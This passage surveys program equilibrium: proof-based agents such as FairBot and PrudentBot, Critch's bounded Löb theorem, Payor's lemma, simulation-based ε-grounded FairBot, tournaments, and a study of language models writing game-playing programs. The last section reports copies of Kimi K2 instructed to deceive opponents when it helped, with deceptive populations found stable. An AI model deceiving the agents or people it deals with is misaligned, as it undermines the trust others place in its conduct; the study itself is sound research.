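PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot at level 0 because everything is provable there. It cooperates again at level 1 because FairBot has cooperated so far and the DefectBot test has nothing to examine yet. FairBot passes the test at level 2 because it defected against DefectBot at level 1. It passes at every later level too, so both programs keep cooperating. PrudentBot also cooperates with CooperateBot through level 1, but CooperateBot fails the test at level 2 because it cooperated with DefectBot at level 1. PrudentBot defects from then on and gets its payoff of 3.

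If the test used PA instead of PA+1, it would have to include level 0, where FairBot cooperates with DefectBot. FairBot would fail the test at level 1, so PrudentBot would defect, and from level 2 onwards FairBot would defect as well. PrudentBot could not cooperate with itself either, because it also cooperates with DefectBot at level 0.

The logical reason is that FairBot defects against DefectBot only because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. To prove that there is no such proof, a theory has to prove that PA is consistent. *Intuitive cooperation*, an informal retelling, replaces the theory with a trusted adviser called Shady, who can't vouch for his own honesty and has to phone a friend.

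Barasz and colleagues prove that even a cleverer formula couldn't do without DefectBot. Suppose an agent refers to no other agents and provably cooperates with FairBot. FairBot then provably cooperates in return. Since the agent considers only what is provable about its opponent's move against it, it can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot and has to cooperate with both. Nesov's program from 2010, which first tries to prove that it can defect while the opponent cooperates, fails in the opposite way, by losing FairBot's cooperation. It defects at level 0, and FairBot then defects from level 1.

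PrudentBot is less tolerant than FairBot of partners that use different theories. In reply to a question under the announcement, LaVictoire explained that a PrudentBot using PA and PA+1 doesn't cooperate with one using PA+1 and PA+2. To cooperate, each must run its DefectBot test in a theory strong enough to prove the consistency of the theory in which the other looks for a proof of cooperation. Simply replacing PA+1 with PA+100 in the DefectBot test lets PrudentBot cooperate with more partners without making it exploitable.

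### Why no modal agent is simply the best

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against the obvious opponents, which raises the question of whether it is optimal. The first difficulty in answering this is defining "optimal".

No program can do best against every opponent, because somebody can always write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except that program. Restricting the players to modal agents doesn't solve this problem, because whenever two modal agents behave differently against some modal agent, another modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. The paper's example is TrollBot, which cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. TrollBot cooperates with CooperateBot but defects against PrudentBot, because PrudentBot correctly defects against DefectBot.

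A commenter gave a less perverse example of the same problem. In a series of programs that starts with CooperateBot, each later program simulates its opponent's play against the previous program and copies the result. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so the next program defects against PrudentBot, and so on along the series. An agent that gave up its extra point against CooperateBot could have had mutual cooperation with all the others. LaVictoire replied that he expected to meet far more CooperateBots than programs of this type, which is a guess about the population that no theorem about PrudentBot can prove or disprove.

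Another commenter found that no modal agent can get both FairBot and UnfairBot to cooperate with it. UnfairBot cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X *defects* against it. To win over both, an agent would have to cooperate with FairBot and defect against UnfairBot at every level. But at level 0 every □ holds, whoever the opponent is, so the agent makes the same move against both.

Modal agents also check only a limited number of levels. WaitFairBot defects at every level up to some number K, then behaves roughly like FairBot. If K is large enough, any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will have settled on defection before WaitFairBot starts acting like FairBot, so the two defect against each other. LaVictoire mentioned WaitFairBot together with a counterpart called WaitDefectBot. For any modal agent, there is such a pair that the agent can't tell apart, although it ought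 to cooperate with one and defect against the other. A stronger agent can tell that pair apart, but a pair with a larger K will defeat it.

Some programs mimic others. JustBot, for example, cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, even if X defects against JustBot. A program that recognises FairBot's text, cooperates with it and defects against everyone else would therefore exploit JustBot. No modal agent can exploit JustBot this way, because modal agents treat JustBot and FairBot the same.

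One critic preferred CliqueBot on evolutionary grounds. A population of CliqueBots defects against any mutant at once. In a population of FairBots, CooperateBots do as well as everyone else, so they can spread by chance until there are enough of them for DefectBots to exploit. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBots but cooperates with FairBots, so a population of PrudentBots could first drift into one of FairBots. This is a fair point about stability, although CliqueBots are stable because they refuse to cooperate with any program written differently.

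Barasz and colleagues left open whether some natural definition of optimality avoids these obstacles. They thought PrudentBot was good enough for the agents one would realistically meet, since hardly anyone would submit a TrollBot to win a Prisoner's Dilemma. A later commenter on *Modal combat*, Arbital's online introduction to the subject, had come to doubt that there is any deeply useful form of optimality for modal agents, and had moved on to methods that can do more than provability logic allows.

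## Limited proof length, shorter proofs and simulation, 2016 to 2026

Modal agents search through infinitely many proofs, which no real program can do. Many people expected that a FairBot with a high enough limit on proof length would cooperate with itself anyway. Andrew Critch, then a researcher at MIRI, was a little suspicious, and wrote in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, a post on his website, that he had never seen a satisfactory proof. People may not have written up a result they believe because it is hard to write up, and sometimes it is hard to write up because it is false.

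Critch knew about Pudlák's work and the LessWrong posts on the subject, but thought they didn't quite apply, because the programs often mention the length of the proofs about them. FairBot<sub>k</sub>, which checks proofs of up to k characters, has the number k in its source code. If k is too small, raising it produces a different program and so changes the statement that needs a proof. Without this problem, Critch thought, he could probably have cited Pudlák and finished quickly.

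Critch (2016) reports in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to work out what two copies of FairBot<sub>k</sub> do if k is, say, 10<sup>100</sup>. Without hints, all of them got it wrong at first, as he had. Like some readers of the 2010 post, they expected both proof searches to reach the limit and fail, so that both programs would defect.

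### Critch's theorem

Let □<sub>n</sub>P mean "P has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about a number k. Critch proved the following, for any computable function f that grows fast enough:

Suppose PA proves that, for every k, □<sub>f(k)</sub>p(k) → p(k). Then there is a number K such that PA proves p(k) for every k greater than K.

To apply this to FairBot, let p(k) be "FairBot<sub>k</sub> cooperates with FairBot<sub>k</sub>" and let f(k) be k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBot<sub>k</sub> finds it and cooperates, so p(k) is true. PA can prove this from the source code, for all k at once. So p(k) holds for every k above K.

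A single proof of fixed length covers every k above K. To get the result for one particular k, you add a few lines that contain k's digits, and the number of digits grows only with the logarithm of k. If k is large enough, the total length is less than k, so the proof fits within the limit. Critch assumes a proof system that writes numbers in binary and allows abbreviations, so a proof has to spell out a long number only once. This argument is essentially a precise version of cousin_it's "very rough" answer to Wei Dai in 2010.

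Two FairBots with different limits, m and n, need one more change. If n has more than m digits, FairBot<sub>m</sub> can't fit its opponent's source code into a proof. Critch lets the limit increase with the length of the opponent's code. Then any two FairBots cooperate if m and n are both above some threshold. The same is true of any two programs that provably cooperate when there is a proof within the limit that the opponent cooperates, even if one is in C++ and the other in Python. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published a version of the paper in 2019.

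The theorem shows that a threshold for "large" exists without calculating it, and it limits the length of the proof, not the time needed to find it. It settles Critch's doubt by showing that a length limit doesn't destroy Löbian cooperation, but the computation needed in practice is still the problem it was in 2010.

It also matters which proof a program looks for. The argument doesn't depend on cooperation being the better outcome, as the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld explained to Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a 2026 podcast interview. With the labels swapped, a program defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and cooperates otherwise. Two of these programs defect against each other, by the same reasoning. Filan compared this to self-fulfilling prophecies, where you want to set up the good one.

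### Payor's lemma

In 2023 Critch published a shorter route to cooperation in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*. It uses a lemma by James Payor:

If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

Payor's original version had ↔ in place of the last arrow, but Critch noticed that one direction is enough. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* reads x as "everyone in the group cooperates" and □x → x as "the group is trustworthy", meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it does. The lemma then says that if a group provably cooperates whenever it can verify its own trustworthiness, it cooperates. PA proves each of these lines:

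1. x → (□x → x), because an implication is true whenever its conclusion is.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1. If x has a proof, adding line 1 to it gives a proof of □x → x.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because line 4 has a proof.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, this one doesn't need the statement φ, and the only self-reference is in the programs. The proof needs only two rules: if PA proves something, PA proves that it is provable, and if an implication and its premise are both provable, so is the conclusion. It doesn't use the fact that whatever is provable is provably provable. As *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out, the lemma therefore holds in every normal modal logic, a large family of logics that share these two rules. Critch counted about 6 lines of logic, compared with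 about 18 for an argument that first proves Löb's theorem.

He used the lemma for groups. Suppose A, B and C each have their own proof system, and E is the statement that all three cooperate. Each of them cooperates if its system proves "if all our systems prove E, then E". If all three find such a proof, all three cooperate, which makes E true. This is the assumption of the lemma, with □ read as "all three systems prove", so E follows. (cousin_it's "we both prove" from 2010 did the same job for two programs.)

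For two players, FairBot looks for a proof of B, "the opponent cooperates". A program in Payor's style looks for a proof of □A → B, where A is "I cooperate". Although this statement is weaker, the program cooperates no more often than FairBot, as a commenter on Critch's post showed. If B is provable, so is □A → B. Conversely, if □A → B is provable, the program cooperates, and PA can check this, so □A is provable, and therefore B is too. Payor's lemma improves the proof of cooperation, but without length limits the program makes exactly the same moves as FairBot and is unexploitable for the same reason.

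Another reader pointed out that in the group version, a member would also cooperate if it could prove that no proof of E exists, since an implication with a false premise is true. The reply was that this can't happen, because a consistent theory never proves that it has no proof of a given statement. This protection weakens with length limits, because a theory can prove that E has no proof up to some length by going through every proof that short. If the program searches far enough to find that long proof, it could cooperate with DefectBot. A bounded version has to set its limits to prevent this. Critch sketched such a version in the comments but hadn't worked out the calculations.

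Payor had hoped for something more general than Löb's theorem. By the end of his follow-up, *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, he had noticed that the core mechanism "really does echo Löb's theorem", and he showed that his method can prove the theorem.

### Simulation with a way out

A program that relies on proofs needs an opponent it can prove things about. If the opponent is a large neural network, that may be difficult or impossible, according to Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Running it is easier. But two programs that simply run each other never finish, and in 2019 Oesterheld published a way to stop them:

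```
WITH PROBABILITY ε: C
OTHERWISE: run OPPONENT against this program and copy its move
```

This program is called ε-grounded FairBot, where ε is a small number. A LessWrong commenter had posted nearly the same program in 2013 and called it MimicBot. When two of these programs, A and B, meet, A simulates B, the simulated B simulates A, and so on, until the ε case comes up in one of the simulations. That copy cooperates without simulating its opponent. The program that ran it copies the move, as does every program further up the chain, so both players cooperate.

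How many nested runs does this take on average? Call the number N. With probability ε the program stops at once. With probability 1 − ε it starts one run, and the simulated program is in the same position as the first. So N = (1 − ε)(1 + N), which gives

N = (1 − ε)/ε.

For ε = 0.1 that is 9 runs, and for ε = 0.01 it is 99.

The program can be exploited slightly, because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. With the payoffs used here, DefectBot gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2ε. For ε = 0.01 that is 1.02, still far below the 2 it could have got by cooperating. Cooperation remains the best reply as long as ε is at most 1/2. A smaller ε loses less to DefectBot but makes two cooperative programs run longer.

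Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The ε case corresponds to the first round, and every round before the actual one is simulated.

### Which method is better?

Filan thought the simulations were wasteful, because they go back and forth roughly 1/ε times without producing any new information, while the proof that two FairBots need doesn't depend on ε. Oesterheld mostly agreed, but suggested that a good compiler could recognise the pattern and skip the runs. It could pick the depth at random, or work out that if the innermost simulation returns C, all the outer ones do too. *Acausal normalcy*, an essay on how agents might reach agreements without communicating, also describes proofs as much more efficient, because nested arguments don't overflow the computer's memory as nested simulations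 can.

These comparisons assume that someone has already written the proof. FairBot has to find it, and a brute-force search takes far more computation than 99 runs of a short program. Proofs have the advantage when the programs include rough guidance on what to look for, or when the opponent takes very long to run. A bounded proof search also always ends, whereas a simulation ends only if the opponent does.

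Both FairBots cooperate with CooperateBot and so miss the 3 points they could get by defecting. Filan found this "pretty sad", but Oesterheld wasn't sure. Suppose the other player picks one of several programs at random. The first is CooperateBot, the second cooperates if you cooperate with CooperateBot, the third cooperates if you cooperate with the second, and so on. If you defect against CooperateBot, you gain a point when it comes up but lose the second program's cooperation. Whether to exploit CooperateBot therefore depends on who wrote it. If the author knows the literature on program equilibrium, Oesterheld would suspect that CooperateBot is part of some scheme. In a tournament he would mostly try to exploit it, because many entrants just make mistakes. He called PrudentBot's test against DefectBot "hacky" because it doesn't check what matters, which is whether the opponent would still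 cooperate if you defected.

Oesterheld (2022) proved in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that the FairBot that uses proofs, F, and the one that uses simulation, G, cooperate with each other. If there is a proof that G cooperates, F finds it and cooperates. If F cooperates, G does too, either because of the ε case or because it copies F. So if it is provable that G cooperates, then G cooperates. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that G cooperates, so F and G both cooperate.

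The original PrudentBot defects against G because it requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and G sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld's version requires only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with at least some probability θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε, this version and G cooperate with each other. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects and G cooperates only with probability ε.

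He also included a program by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell that looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". The proof is trivial against an exact copy of itself, because both halves of the sentence are then the same statement. With suitable values of ε and θ, any two of these four programs cooperate and form a program equilibrium, but none of them cooperates with CliqueBot.

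### More than two players

With three players, a program would have to simulate both of the others. Each run then starts 2(1 − ε) new runs on average, which is more than one if ε is below 1/2, so the number of runs can keep growing.

Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, doesn't always work either. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which all three players get 6 if everyone cooperates, but player 2 gets 11 by defecting alone. Player 2 still gets 8 if only one of the others punishes the defection, but gets 5 if both do. Player 1 therefore has to know whom to punish, and a single simulation doesn't show whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

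Their solution is to give every program the same list of random numbers. If the first number is below ε, a program stops and chooses its move. Otherwise it simulates all the players, itself included, and passes them the list with the first number removed. Since all the simulations read the same list, they all stop at the same number. By removing more numbers, a program can simulate earlier "rounds", so it can use any strategy for repeated games and not just ones that react to the last move. With this shared list, simulation can achieve any set of average payoffs that gives every player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them.

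Without a shared list, each program simulates the others with its own random numbers. An occasional defection may then show up in one opponent's simulation but not the other's, so only one opponent punishes it. The example above still works because of how its payoffs add up, but Cooper and colleagues proved that simulation can't, in general, achieve everything Tennenholtz's programs can. The shared list requires coordination too. Programs with slightly different values of ε still stop, but they no longer correspond neatly to repeated games.

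### Tournaments

In the summer of 2013, weeks after Barasz and colleagues announced FairBot and PrudentBot, Alex Mennen organised a tournament on LessWrong. Each entrant submitted one function in the programming language Scheme, which played a single game against every other entry. The function received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return C (cooperate) or D (defect). A program that failed to do so was scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent was scored as if the program had defected, so stalling brought no advantage. The prize was half a bitcoin, then worth about $50.

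Ten seconds isn't much for a proof search. One commenter pointed out that a Löbian entry would have to contain a theorem prover and prove things about both its own prover and the opponent's, which probably made it a poor choice. Others noticed that a tournament isn't quite a Prisoner's Dilemma, because entrants want to finish first, not just collect points. A group of friends could sacrifice their own scores to help one of them win.

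Oesterheld recalled that many of the entries checked the opponent's code for particular words. He told Filan that the winner contained such words itself but defected anyway. He thought the results had little to do with the strategic problem.

Filan took part in a later tournament on Manifold, a prediction market site. Entrants could submit up to three short JavaScript programs and bet on the winner. A program that ran too long was disqualified. Many people wrote programs that cooperated if the opponent's code contained a string that by itself meant "I will cooperate with you". Filan doubted that this made sense, but thought simple text checks were better than nothing for people who couldn't fit a smarter program into the space. He realised too late that a better plan was to submit programs that cooperated only with one likely winner and defected against everyone else, and to bet on that winner.

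### Programs written by language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models read and write such programs. They first showed models 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84% when all the names in the code were replaced with random strings. So it was mostly following the logic of the code, not just recognising famous names. Models did worse on strategies that use random numbers.

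Next, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had two copies of the model Kimi K2 write Python programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, each copy wrote one program, and the two programs played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or a game about collecting coins. The programs could read each other's code, and before the next stage each copy saw its opponent's last program and the results. Some copies had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped. They repeated the experiment ten times.

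The programs examined their opponents' code much less after the first stage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, and most ended up as variants of tit-for-tat that used past moves. The copies of the model still adapted to each other between stages. From the second stage on, a judge model classified only 9.9% of the responses as unrelated to the opponent's previous program.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful types spread. In the coin game, the plain payoff maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of non-deceptive programs was stable, but so was a population of deceptive programs.

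The experiment used no formal verification, and the programs cooperated because of past moves or patterns in the code. Each stage had ten rounds, so the programs could also reward and punish each other for earlier moves. The game cousin_it described is one-shot and has no past moves to look at, so these results provide little evidence about whether language models would write programs that cooperate in it.
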